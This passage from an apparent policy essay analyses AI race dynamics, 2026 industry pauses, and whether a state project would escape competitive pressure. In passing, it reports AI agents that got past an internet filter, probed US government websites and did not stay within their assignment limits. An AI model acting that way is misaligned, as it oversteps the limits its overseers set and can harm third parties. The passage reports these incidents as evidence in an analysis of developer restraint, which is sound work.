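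The change is evidence about one company's promises, and weaker evidence about how that company will act. The old commitment also didn't include a promise to isolate anything. Still, the change shows that even a developer known for caution found an unconditional commitment to stop too burdensome, and isolation would be a longer and more expensive commitment than a pause.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work anyway. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's August report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside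 tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would take the broader step of pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as running code or browsing the web. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to the agent that got past a filter on 20 September. The Associated Press instead links it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

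Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments. A simple race model would not predict that OpenAI would give up a launch while close competitors were still releasing models.

One possible reason is that the models assume everyone already knows how likely a disaster is, whereas the summer's incidents gave the companies new information about the danger. Another is that the models assume a disaster hurts all competitors equally. OpenAI's own research network came under attack, and the company had to answer to its victims, investigators and the public. Harm that falls on the developer itself gives it a reason to be cautious even when its lead is small.

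The August pauses were also short. A two-week pause uses up about 12 per cent of a four-month lead, far less than years of isolated research would. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some work at about the same time, so neither paused while the other continued at full speed.

But not all the companies stopped. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with restricted initial access. As of early October, OpenAI did not appear to have announced an end to its September pause, so it was too early to tell how long a company would hold back while its rivals moved ahead.

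Some executives want AI companies to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that step, but neither executive committed his company to a slower pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

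These events weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, since two leading companies stopped valuable work though no law required it. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would accept permanent isolation, because the companies paused after their systems had done harm, and did so to repair their safeguards and continue.

### Whether a state project would escape the pressure

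A government can pay for isolation out of taxes, so it does not need to sell its best model. It can also reduce the number of competitors. In the 2013 model with public abilities, μ = 2 and total enmity, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent with five teams and 42 per cent with two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. If the United States and China each combined its leading companies, the race would have two teams.

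But two governments may fear each other more than five companies do. If enmity is 0.5 among the companies and 1 between the states, the risk is 45 per cent with five companies, and the merger lowers it only to 42 per cent. How much a merger reduces the risk therefore depends on whether governments can combine the teams without turning a commercial contest into a military one. That would be difficult in an isolated crash programme whose aims include sabotaging foreign projects.

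A state project would also lack some of the pressures that may have encouraged the companies to pause. It would have no customers to reassure, and it could classify the accident that made the pause necessary. Officials who believed a rival was weeks behind could drop a safeguard for the same reason that Anthropic changed its policy. Journalists could report Anthropic's change within days because the company published its new policy, but a secret project could relax its rules in a classified memo, and its rivals might find out before its own legislature.
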